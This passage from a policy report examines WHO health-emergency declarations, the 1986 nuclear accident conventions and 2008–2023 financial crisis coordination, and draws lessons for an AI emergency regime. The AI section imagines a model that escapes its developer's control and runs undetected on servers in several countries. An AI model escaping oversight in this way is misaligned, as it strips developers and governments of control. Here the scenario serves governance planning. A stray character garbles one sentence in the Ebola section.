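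The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split about evenly on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. China had reported more than 500 cases, and a few travellers had carried the virus abroad. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration and complained that the system was "restrictive and binary" because it had no level of alert below a full emergency. Tedros did not declare one. When the committee met again on 30 January, there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries, and the virus was spreading between people outside China. Nearly every member now supported a declaration, and Tedros declared an emergency the same day.

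The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led at WHO's request, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, about a week before WHO declared one. The panel put more weight on what followed the declaration, and called February a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen. They did little in the four weeks after the declaration, so it is doubtful that an extra week would have led them to do much more. Many began to act only around 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time.

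A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* called the response "a massive global failure" in 2022 and criticised WHO for acting too slowly. WHO replied that the report had omitted or misread important facts, including some about how quickly WHO had acted. Tedros has often pointed out that when WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. This is a fair defence of the declaration, but it also suggests that a formal finding of emergency may not be enough to get governments to act.

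### How consistently committees have decided

For *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations* (2020), Mullen, Potter and colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and noted which of the definition's three criteria each statement relied on: whether the event was extraordinary, whether it endangered other countries through international spread, and whether it needed a coordinated response. The committees often interpreted these criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and many statements did not explain which criteria the event had met. The study used the published statements, not the discussions behind them, so some of the inconsistency may come from the drafting, although governments also have only the statements to rely on.

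The Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 is the clearest example. The committee advised against a declaration three times. In April 2019 it said a declaration would bring no "added benefit", which is not a criterion in the Regulations. Eccleston-Turner and Kamradt-Scott, in *Transparency in IHR emergency committee decision making* (2019), argued that the committee had gone beyond its legal test. By June more than 1,400 people had died and the virus had reached Uganda. The committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said a declaration would bring no gain and could do a lot of harm through border closures and damage to Congo's economy. Tedros rejected the idea of declaring an emergency to raise money. He declared one in July, three days after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people with an international airport.

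The committee understandably tried to protect Congo from governments that its members expected to misuse an emergency declaration. But judging whether a declaration would do good requires a political forecast, which virologists have no special training to make. When the committee does not declare an emergency, outsiders also cannot tell whether it思 found none or thought that declaring one would be inconvenient.

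Hoffman and Silverberg, in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (2018), compared the timing of the international response to H1N1, Ebola and Zika. The more severe outbreaks did not get faster declarations. Hoffman and Silverberg suggested that the response came sooner when Americans were among the infected and when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays. With three cases this is only a hypothesis, but it is an uncomfortable one because the system is supposed to protect poor countries too.

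### How far states followed the advice

WHO nearly always advises against closing borders, and many states do it anyway. Stocking's panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond WHO's advice during the West African Ebola epidemic. In *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2017), Rhymer and Speare looked for the travel policies of all 196 parties to the Regulations and judged that 58, or 30 per cent, had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations.

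Compliance was worse in 2020. On 7 February, eight days after the declaration, WHO counted 72 states that had restricted travel, only 23 of which had officially reported their measures to it. So about two-thirds had neglected even their binding duty to explain, which takes almost no effort to fulfil. By late April almost every country had some travel restriction in place.

These figures overstate lawbreaking, because the Regulations permit stricter measures when a state has evidence for them. WHO's advice may also have been wrong in some cases. *Evidence of the effectiveness of travel-related measures during the early phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 29 studies, most of them based on models. The studies generally found that early restrictions, above all the closure of Wuhan, had slowed the spread of the virus, although the quality of the evidence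 was low. It can be sensible for a state to ignore a recommendation based on experience with a different disease.

Governments that expect travel bans have a reason to delay reporting outbreaks. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the world was punishing it for good science. The WHO cannot promise a reporting government better treatment, because it can only make recommendations to other countries.

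Travel advice is also the hardest for WHO to get states to follow voluntarily, since closing a border is quick and popular and the burden falls largely on foreigners. Researchers have studied it more than any other part of WHO's advice, perhaps because border closures are easy to see from abroad. Much less is known about whether states follow advice to test more patients or train nurses, which they may be more willing to accept.

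### The 2024 amendments

After the pandemic, states negotiated changes to the Regulations and adopted them at the World Health Assembly on 1 June 2024. The best-known change is a new, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". A PHEIC qualifies if it is caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several states, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk of it happening is enough. The fourth condition is that the disease requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving whole governments and societies.

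States added the new level above a PHEIC, although the committee of January 2020 had wanted one below it. WHO's recommendations are still not binding at the new level, and the amended Regulations attach few consequences to a pandemic emergency that an ordinary PHEIC would not have. The separate WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 may add to these consequences, as it is meant to set aside part of the world's output of vaccines and medicines for WHO to distribute in a pandemic emergency.

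Other amendments require WHO to work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines in an emergency, and set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding. A new committee of states will oversee implementation, but the text describes it as "facilitative and consultative in nature only", so it cannot punish anyone.

The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025. In 2026 WHO reported that the new text applied to 182 of the 196 parties. Four of the other 14, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, had rejected an earlier set of amendments that shortened the deadlines, so the 2024 changes could not take effect for them until September 2026. The parties that rejected the 2024 changes outright include Italy, Israel and the United States. The United States did so in July 2025, as Aboulenein (2025) reported in *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. The US health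 secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments threatened national sovereignty. Tedros regretted the decision and replied that WHO cannot impose lockdowns or override national policy. The text supports his reply, since it affirms states' sovereign right to make their own health laws and nothing in the amendments turns a recommendation into an order.

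### The American withdrawal

The United States then left WHO. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Its effect on American duties under the Regulations is unclear, because they do not cover a party that gives up its WHO membership. They only allow a country outside WHO to join them by notifying its acceptance, and to leave on six months' notice. The United States may still be bound by the older text until it says otherwise, or its obligations may have ended with its membership. The answer may not matter much in practice, because WHO could not enforce the duties in either case.

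The lost funding matters more. The United States had been WHO's largest funder and gave about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and shed staff. The Director-General can still declare an emergency as quickly as before, since this takes one official and a consultation, but the surveillance before a declaration and the assistance after it cost money. A future AI body that depended on one or two leading AI powers would be at least as exposed.

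### Ebola in 2026

The first emergency under the amended Regulations came within eight months. On 15 May 2026 Congo and Uganda confirmed outbreaks of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. Two days later WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced an emergency, though not a pandemic emergency. Tedros had consulted both governments but had not yet convened a committee. The Regulations allow a declaration before a committee meets if the Director-General and the affected states agree, but all eight earlier declarations had followed a committee meeting. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave the first temporary recommendations on 22 May.

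This was about as fast as the procedure can go, and much faster than in 2014. But the virus had already been spreading for a long time. The day before the declaration, Congo's Ituri province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and WHO believed the true outbreak was much larger. The delay was now in detection, as in the Australian breach, rather than in the decision, as in 2014.

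Uganda found no new cases between 16 July and the committee's second meeting in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), but the epidemic in Congo continued to grow. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Tedros extended the emergency on 18 November. WHO regards worsening insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Many of the recent deaths occurred outside treatment centres, among people health workers had reached too late or not at all.

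## The nuclear accident conventions of 1986

At 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine ran out of control and exploded. The Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning, instruments at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away, detected radioactivity that the staff could not trace to their own reactors. Managers evacuated about 800 people, and forecasters worked out that the wind had come from the east, according to Kyiv Post. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, then asked again that afternoon, and the authorities denied it both times. After six hours of denials, by Time magazine's count, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. that gave no date for the accident and did not mention radiation.

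Almost 68 hours had passed since the explosion. Other governments could have used that time, for instance to keep cattle indoors so that radioactive iodine did not get into milk. Even then they had little information. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* notes that the world did not learn the precise sequence of events for months. Soviet experts gave a detailed account at a meeting in Vienna in late August.

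States negotiated two treaties in four months, and the member states of the IAEA adopted both on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident came into force a month later, since it needed the consent of only three states. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency followed in February 1987.

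The groundwork for the conventions predated Chernobyl. States had given up on a draft treaty about emergency assistance in the 1960s. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they decided to start with voluntary guidelines because a binding treaty would take too long, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985. These did not make the Soviet Union speak up in 1986, but they gave negotiators a starting point, which probably explains part of the speed with which the conventions were agreed. The conventions also required fairly little of the states that signed them.

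### The duty to notify

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and has crossed a border or may cross one in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". As in the health regulations, the duty applies to threats as well as to harm that has already occurred. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, transport, radioactive sources in medicine and industry, and power supplies in satellites. The state must report even when a private company runs the plant.

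The Early Notification Convention does not define "radiological safety significance" or attach a radiation dose to it. The state that had the accident is therefore the first to judge whether the accident was significant, and it has the most to gain from deciding that it was not. The IAEA cannot overrule that decision. Another state could start a formal dispute, but the dispute could spend up to a year in negotiation before going to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and states may opt out of both.

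The European Community chose a firmer trigger for its own alert system in 1987. A member must notify the others when it intends to take measures to protect its population from a radiological accident. A government that evacuates a town can hardly tell its neighbours that nothing significant has happened. But a government that does not intend to protect its own people has no duty to notify under this trigger.

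Once the global duty applies, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected. The convention sets no deadline in hours, unlike the health regulations with their 24. The first message needs only the nature, time and place of the accident, and the IAEA must pass it on forthwith to its members and to other states at risk. A fuller report must follow "promptly". It covers:

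- the facility and the assumed or established cause;
- how the accident is likely to develop;
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable;
- the weather, and the results of radiation monitoring;
- protective measures outside the site, and how the release should behave over time.

The state has to provide only the data it has at the time, but it must do so even if its investigation is unfinished. It must then send updates, including notice of when the emergency ends, and it may mark information as confidential. Each party must keep a contact point available at all hours.

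The convention's large omission is that it does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, providing only that they "may notify". The duty to notify covers a military submarine's reactor but not its warheads. In a commentary in a volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, the lawyer Berthold Moser calls the omission regrettable and explains that the nuclear powers would not put their military sector under international rules. India complained about the gap when it signed. The five recognised nuclear powers, however, announced in 1986 that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

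Neither treaty has an equivalent of WHO's emergency declaration. The accident state reports to the IAEA, the IAEA relays the report, and each government decides for itself how seriously to take the accident. The notification convention also gives the agency no procedure for acting on unofficial reports, whereas WHO can act on them. The convention still has wide membership. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and four international organisations.

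### Help on request

The second treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a state ask other parties, the IAEA or other organisations for help, even if the accident began in another country. Nobody may send a team uninvited. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and say so, but it has no duty to help.

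The requesting state directs the operation on its territory. The helpers name someone to supervise their staff and equipment, and that person works with the local authorities. The requesting state pays the costs unless the helpers offer assistance for free, though they should take account of the needs of poorer countries and may waive the bill later. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time.

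Much of the treaty deals with lawsuits and taxes. The requesting state must give foreign personnel immunity from arrest and legal process for their official work. It may not sue them for damage they cause, and it must handle claims that others bring against them and compensate them for injuries or lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct. States can opt out of many of these rules when they join. Without such rules, a foreign crew would have to negotiate its legal position during the emergency.

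### From two treaties to a working system

Before Three Mile Island, the IAEA had only a minor part in emergency planning. It now has an Incident and Emergency Centre with a 24-hour contact point, set up in its present form in 2005. The centre deals with negligence and deliberate acts as well as accidents, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*. The agency widened its work through operating manuals and agreed practice, including for events outside the strict scope of the treaties, and states did not amend either convention to allow this.

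Notifications go through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. The IAEA has said that over 1,500 people in 173 member states and 21 international organisations use its alert and assistance systems. HSToday reported that a companion system maps radiation readings that states voluntarily share from fixed stations around the world.

Most events the IAEA learns about are far less serious than a disaster. In 2019 it learned of 245 events that involved or may have involved radiation, according to its *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*. Almost none of them can have met the treaty's threshold for mandatory reporting. States seem willing to report much more than the treaty requires when reporting is routine and carries no penalty.

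The assistance convention obliges its parties to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend, which they do by registering with a response network. More than 30 states have registered, according to the IAEA, out of more than 120 parties. The duty applies only within the limits of a state's capabilities, and many of the others may have nothing to offer. But a network of this size depends heavily on a few well-equipped countries.

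The agency also runs about ten exercises a year at three levels of difficulty. The largest take place every three to five years, most recently on 24 and 25 June 2025, when countries practised exchanging information and protecting the public after a simulated major release, according to JOIFF's *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis* (2025).

The public mostly knows the system through the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated 7 and Three Mile Island 5. A rating has no legal effect, which avoids one of the problems of the 2009 influenza alert. But each country rates its own events, so wishful thinking may lead it to rate them too low.

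### Goiânia, 1987

The first serious test of the conventions began on 13 September 1987, when two men looking for scrap metal in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had abandoned. They sold the parts to a scrapyard, whose owner saw that the powder inside, which was caesium-137, glowed blue and gave some to family and friends. When people fell ill, doctors first suspected a tropical disease. On 29 September a physicist identified the cause with a borrowed radiation detector. Four people died within weeks, and monitoring of about 112,000 residents found 249 with contamination.

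Brazil asked the IAEA for help, and doctors and radiation specialists came from several countries. Brazil had signed the Assistance Convention but did not ratify it until 1990, so the convention served as a template before it was legally binding on Brazil. The Early Notification Convention would have been little use. It covers medical sources, but only when a dangerous amount of radioactive material is likely to cross a border, and that was not likely here. The Assistance Convention was a better fit because it applies to any "radiological emergency", a broader term that it does not define.

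The 16 days between the theft of the source and the diagnosis did far more harm than any diplomatic delay. Nobody in authority knew the source was gone, so no government was hiding anything.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency on the day of the earthquake, so notification succeeded by the standard of Chernobyl.

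The problems came in later reporting. Japan rated the accident 4 on the event scale on 12 March and 5 on 18 March, and raised it to 7 only on 12 April. France's nuclear regulator had rated it 6 by 15 March. The plant's owner did not confirm the meltdowns until May. In early April it released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had told it beforehand. Japan's government later acknowledged in a report to the IAEA that it should have informed its neighbours better.

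Critics accused the IAEA of being slow and of merely repeating what the Japanese government told it. The agency published regular updates, but it relied on Japanese information and at first offered little independent judgement of how serious the accident might become. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked Japan for more detail and flew to Tokyo within a week to press for it. He told the agency's board on 21 March that the emergency arrangements dated from the 1980s, before the information revolution, and needed to be reviewed.

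Governments that wanted an assessment made their own, which also had risks. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres. The American advice rested partly on a mistaken belief that a pool of spent fuel had lost its water. A trusted common assessment might have helped, but one based on the same poor information could have spread the error to every country.

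In September 2011 IAEA members approved an action plan that expanded the agency's role in an emergency from passing messages on to also analysing the available information and publishing forecasts of possible consequences. The IAEA now lists "assessment and prognosis" as one of the centre's five response roles, alongside exchanging information, arranging assistance on request, coordinating with other organisations and informing the public. Amano had also suggested that IAEA teams review one reactor in ten, picked at random, but the plan left safety reviews voluntary. The plan invited states to consider amending the notification convention, but they have not amended it.

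### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022. Its six reactors no longer generate power but still need electricity to keep their fuel cool, as Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) explained. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only working external power line, reportedly because of military activity, and had to rely on diesel generators for the 28th time in the war. Staff shut down two of the four running generators and turned off the heating to save diesel, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

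The IAEA has stationed experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants since 2022, and it knew within a day or so how many pumps were running and that the fuel would last for more than ten days. But it could not order either army to stop shooting at power lines. The director general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated with both governments until a local ceasefire took effect on 5 December, the ninth that the agency had arranged. Crews then completed the repairs while an IAEA team observed, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). The Assistance Convention asks the agency to offer its "good offices" in an emergency, which means helping parties to reach an agreement, and arranging these ceasefires may be the most useful way it has done so.

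The agency has no power to shut a reactor either. In June 2023 Ukraine's regulator ordered the plant to put its last hot reactor into cold shutdown, the safest state. The Russian operators kept one reactor hot until April 2024 to supply heating. IAEA experts at the site could only report this and urge the plant to find another source of heat.

This limit applies in peacetime as well. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume describes the state that operates the plant as fully responsible for its safety. Under the main safety treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments review each other's national reports every three years, with no penalties for a bad one. An IAEA official who believed that a reactor was about to fail could warn the government concerned, offer experts and tell other countries what the agency knew, but only the government or the operator could switch the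 reactor off.

Zaporizhzhia also shows that the duty to notify is ambiguous. The duty falls on the state whose facility it is, or that has jurisdiction or control over the people running it. Nearly every government regards the plant as Ukraine's, but Russia controls and claims it. If an accident happened there, each state could say the other was responsible, and each would have a reason to give its own account of it.

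### What would carry over to AI

Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA usually borrow its inspections, but the notification procedure would be much easier to copy. In the earlier example of an escaped model with copies in four countries, a similar convention would require the developer's home state to immediately tell those countries and a central office what it knew: which model had escaped and when, the suspected cause, what the model could do, which accounts and network addresses the copies were using, and what anyone had done to stop them. This list is fairly close to the nuclear one, with network traffic in place of weather conditions. The four governments could start searching their own data centres without waiting for an order.

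The rules on assistance look just as useful. Engineers from abroad might have to disconnect servers that also store a hospital's records, and they would want to know in advance who pays if something breaks. States could begin with voluntary guidelines on all this, as they did in 1984 and 1985. They would then have a text ready if a disaster made them more willing to accept binding duties.

Confidentiality would be harder to handle in AI emergencies than in nuclear ones. An AI report might describe a weakness that hackers could exploit within hours, before other developers had fixed it, whereas knowing the height of a radioactive plume does not help anyone cause another accident. The nuclear practice of telling every member state at once may therefore be wrong for some AI emergencies, but telling only a small group first would leave the other states unsure what information they had missed.

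A deeper difference is that radiation can be measured from abroad. The Soviet Union kept Chernobyl secret for less than three days because Swedish instruments detected the radiation, and every government with a reactor has since known that its neighbours would probably detect a large release. This makes honest reporting the sensible choice even for a secretive state, though states do not always report. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, at levels too low to harm anyone there. Olivier Masson, Georg Steinhauser and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia has denied this, and no state has reported the release as its own. Even without a report, other governments knew that something had happened and roughly where.

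In an AI emergency, foreign governments might not even know that something had happened. Some emergencies would be obvious from outside. If a major AI provider failed, its customers would notice within minutes. But an escaped model that did nothing conspicuous might be visible only to its developer, and perhaps not even to them. OpenAI was slow to notice the Australian breach. No equivalent of the Forsmark instruments exists for detecting an escaped model, and in some cases the home government would know no more than foreign ones.

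An AI notification treaty would therefore need measures that the nuclear treaty largely did not. Each state would have to require its companies to report to it, or it would have nothing to pass on. The central office would need WHO's ability to follow up unofficial reports, since a worried employee or a cloud company that notices strange traffic on its machines may be the closest equivalent to a radiation detector. The treaty would also need a way to trace incidents to their source. *International AI Institutions* describes one proposal for an agency with forensic methods to identify who was responsible for a "rogue" AI. For Chernobyl, wind maps were enough to identify the source within a day.

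The treaty would also have to specify which state must report an accident. A model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the customer who set it a task may be in three different countries, so confusion like that at Zaporizhzhia could be normal. Requiring every state that knows of the emergency to report it would produce duplicate reports, but that seems better than three governments each waiting for another to report.

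The nuclear case gives some reason to think that rival powers would sign a similar treaty on AI. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined the notification convention during the Cold War. However, the Soviet Union had just suffered a public humiliation, and foreign instruments had already removed most of the secrecy it gave up. Both countries also kept their weapons out of the binding duty to notify. The United States and China would probably insist on the same exemption for military AI, so the treaty would not guarantee a warning if one of those systems escaped control.

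## How central banks and finance ministries act together in a crisis

The health and nuclear systems rest on treaties that require states to report emergencies but not to do much about them. In finance, no treaty requires a central bank, the institution that issues a country's currency, to help its foreign counterparts through a panic. Yet in the autumn of 2008, central banks and finance ministries cut interest rates together, lent each other hundreds of billions of dollars and rescued banks on both sides of the Atlantic, much of it within a month. They used powers they already had under national law, and coordinated by telephone and at hastily arranged meetings.

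### Autumn 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank that operated worldwide, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Banks stopped lending to each other because nobody knew which would fail next. Governments did not cooperate much at first. On 30 September Ireland guaranteed nearly everything its main banks owed, without consulting its neighbours, and British savers began moving money into Irish banks.

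Central banks also disagreed. The European Central Bank was reluctant to cut interest rates only a week before it did so, because it feared inflation (PBS, 2008). At 7 a.m. in Washington on 8 October, the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) announced simultaneous cuts by the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland. The Federal Reserve lowered its main rate by half a percentage point to 1.5 per cent. The Bank of Japan did not cut but expressed "strong support". China's central bank did not sign the statement but cut its own rates by 0.27 percentage points later that day, according to ThinkAdvisor (2008).

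Legally, these were separate national decisions. Each central bank acted under its own rules and could have refused, and the statement did not commit any of them to further action. The Chinese cut suggests that a government can join this sort of action without joining the group that organises it.

The rate cut did not end the panic. American share prices fell by about 7 per cent the next day. Not everyone was cooperating, either. On 8 October the British government used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank.

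On 10 October 2008 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Washington and published a plan about a page long. They promised to keep important banks from failing, get credit moving, let banks raise capital from governments, protect deposits and restart the market in mortgages. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and the plan contained no sums of money. Ministers from the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, met the next day, and euro-area leaders agreed on a similar approach in Paris on 12 October. On 13 October Britain put £37 billion into three banks, and on 14 October the United States set aside $250 billion to invest in its own banks.

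Share prices jumped on 13 October. The public money probably helped more than the rate cut, though so many measures arrived within a few days that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The American money was available only because Congress had approved a $700 billion rescue fund on 3 October, after the House of Representatives had rejected an earlier version. Without that vote, the US Treasury could have signed the G7 plan but not carried out its most expensive part.

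At their first summit, on 14 and 15 November, the G20's leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By March 2009 the World Bank had found that 17 of the 20 had brought in measures that restricted trade. The promise was no less binding than the G7 plan, but governments had much stronger reasons of their own to save their banks than to resist pressure from domestic industries.

### How a swap line works

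Many banks outside the United States had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy long-term assets. When they could no longer renew those loans, their own central banks could not help much, since only the Federal Reserve can create dollars. A swap line solves this by letting a foreign central bank exchange its own currency for dollars and reverse the exchange later.

Suppose French and German banks need $10 billion that nobody will lend them. With the euro worth $1.25, the European Central Bank gives the Federal Reserve €8 billion in exchange for $10 billion, which it lends to the banks against collateral. Twelve weeks later it returns the $10 billion, plus $70 million in interest at 3 per cent a year, and gets its €8 billion back. Even if the euro has fallen to $1.10 by then, the Federal Reserve receives the full $10 billion, because the two central banks fixed the exchange rate for both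 transactions at the start. If a French bank cannot repay its loan, the European Central Bank bears the loss. According to the economics blog Money and Banking, this is because it knows the borrowers and can best enforce its claims against them.

The Federal Reserve set up its first swap lines in December 2007 with the European and Swiss central banks, and had 14 partners by the end of October 2008. Use peaked at $583 billion in December 2008, about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). The Federal Reserve relied on its ordinary power to trade in financial markets, not the emergency section of the Federal Reserve Act, so nobody had to make a declaration first. It has reported no losses on the programme, according to the same paper.

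The swap lines expired in February 2010, and the Federal Reserve had to renew them in May, when Europe's debt crisis caused another shortage of dollars, according to Brookings. In October 2013 six central banks turned their temporary lines into standing ones with no expiry date, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*. This is an unusual case in which an expiry date was mainly a hindrance. Removing it did little harm because a swap line, unlike an order to shut down a computer system, takes nothing from anyone who does not ask to use it.

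Standing arrangements also made the next response faster. *The Fed's Dollar Liquidity Swap Lines* (Wells 2024) describes how trading in dollars seized up in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread and holders of dollars kept them. On 15 March the Federal Reserve and its five standing partners made the existing lines cheaper to use, and on 19 March the Federal Reserve reopened lines with the other nine central banks from 2008. Assembling the same group the first time had taken more than ten months. Use of the lines peaked at nearly $450 billion in May 2020 and fell below $100 billion by August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

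### Countries without a swap line

The 14 swap partners of 2008 covered 28 countries, counting each member of the euro area, when the International Monetary Fund had 185 members. *This Time Is Different?*, a chapter in an academic book on central bank cooperation, calls the swaps "selective". Most partners were rich, and Brookings describes the few emerging economies among them, such as Brazil and Singapore, as critical to global markets, with apparently strong institutions.

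The Federal Reserve refused a swap line to Iceland, whose banks had grown far too large for its central bank to support. Iceland had no right to one and nowhere to appeal. The Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* justifies the programme by the risk that dollar shortages abroad would disrupt financial conditions in the United States. By that standard, a small country whose economy had collapsed completely could still fail to qualify. The policy is defensible for an institution that answers to the US Congress, but it is a poor model for an AI emergency service that small countries are supposed to rely on.

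In March 2020 the Federal Reserve also offered other central banks dollars in exchange for US government bonds. This gave more countries access to dollars, but only if they already owned such bonds, and few used it.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the main alternative for countries without a swap line. It uses money from all its members to lend to any member that cannot meet its foreign payments. Since 1995 it has had a fast procedure, the Emergency Financing Mechanism. The government negotiates terms with IMF staff, and the board can decide within two or three days of receiving the papers. In 2008 Hungary got its loan nine days after reaching a deal with the staff. Iceland waited almost four weeks for $2.1 billion, partly because of a dispute with Britain and the Netherlands over savers' money in Landsbanki.

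IMF loans usually come with conditions on how a government runs its economy, so some governments wait too long to ask for them. *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*, by the research firm Exante Data, found that the Federal Reserve's swap lines supplied money faster and in much larger amounts than the IMF in 2020, as they had in 2008. But the IMF, unlike the Federal Reserve, has to consider a request from any member.

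### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was created in response to the 2008 crisis, so it had no part in the rescues. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with bodies such as the IMF. It has a small secretariat in Basel, and its chair is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) decisions "shall not be binding", according to a notice at the front of its *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The G20's leaders founded it by agreement among themselves, without a treaty for parliaments to ratify, and most of its members are officials who cannot commit their legislatures to spend money or change the law. The FSB therefore issues recommendations, checks how far members have followed them and publishes the results.

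Its most important recommendations concern resolution, an orderly way of dealing with a failing bank so that customers keep their accounts and taxpayers do not bear the losses. The main tool is a "bail-in". Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, funded by 85 from depositors, 10 from bondholders and 5 from shareholders. If it loses 8, the shareholders lose everything and the bank cannot repay its bondholders in full. In a bail-in, the authorities cancel the bonds and give the bondholders the bank's shares instead. The bank now has assets of 92 and owes only 85, all of it to depositors, who can keep using their accounts.

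A bail-in is much harder when the bank operates in several countries. If a Swiss bank fails, regulators in New York and London may want to seize its local assets to protect local customers, which could make the Swiss plan collapse. Under the FSB's 2011 standard, the home regulator of each global bank should therefore maintain a crisis management group with regulators from the main countries where the bank operates. According to the FSB (2026), such groups have existed for more than ten years. They meet in ordinary times to plan who would do what in a crisis. The usual plan is for the home authority to carry out a single bail-in at the parent company while the foreign regulators leave the subsidiaries open.

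In these arrangements, the home regulator decides and gives the orders under national law, and no international official has power over a bank. The group exists so that foreign regulators will understand the decision and not obstruct it. A similar group for each leading AI company could bring together the governments that host its data centres and would not need a new treaty.

### The Credit Suisse weekend

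The Toronto Centre notes that Credit Suisse was one of 30 banks on the Financial Stability Board's 2022 list of global banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. In the summer of 2022, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, initiated intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group. In October, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day amid rumours on social media that the bank was insolvent. The bank survived on its own reserves, and the regulators used the following months to prepare.

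FINMA's preparations for a bail-in were well advanced. It had the bank valued twice, resolved several technical problems with British and American regulators, and circulated legal documents in nearly final form. It calculated that after a full bail-in the bank would have reopened with capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, several times the usual requirement.

On 10 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, and worry spread to other weak banks. Large withdrawals from Credit Suisse resumed on Wednesday 15 March, and the Swiss National Bank made 50 billion francs available to it. On Sunday 19 March UBS, a larger rival, agreed to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs, with a government guarantee against some of the losses. The authorities had set the bail-in plan aside, but FINMA told the FSB that it would have carried out the plan that day if the banks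 had not reached a deal.

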